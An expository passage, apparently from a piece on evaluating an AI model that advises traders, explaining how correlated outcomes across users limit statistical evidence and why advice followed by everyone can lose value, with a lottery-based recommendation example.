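With a correlation *r* of 0.01, a million users are equivalent to about 100 independent trials, and so are ten million, because the equivalent number of trials can never exceed 1/*r*. Separating B from A by two standard errors takes 64 independent trials, so no number of users is enough if the correlation is above 1/64, or about 1.6%.

So an evaluator should count separate events and look for results from different weeks, places and kinds of decision. If each week's users share one ship, 64 weeks of results are far more informative than results from another million users in the same week. Comparing two assistants helps if both sets of users depend on the same ships, because the shared luck mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when comparing B with A, because A involves no luck.

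When many people use the same assistant, the same mistake can affect all of them, and so can the same luck. A thousand human advisers would probably not all miss a notice that a port was closing, but an assistant that misses it once may miss it for every user. If a million users suffer losses because one port closed, we can't tell from the losses alone whether the assistant was careless or the port closed without warning.

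Advice can also lose its value when everyone follows it. Suppose buyers at B's port will pay for only 100,000 cargoes, chosen at random from those that arrive. If a million traders choose B, each one's expected value falls from 2 to 0.2, below A's 1. Recommending B to 100,000 traders and A to the rest gives the highest total. If the assistant picks the 100,000 by lottery, everyone has the same expected value before the draw, 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. But an evaluator who graded the answers one at a time would mark down the 900,000 that recommended A, because any one of those traders could have expected almost 2 by being the only one to switch to B.
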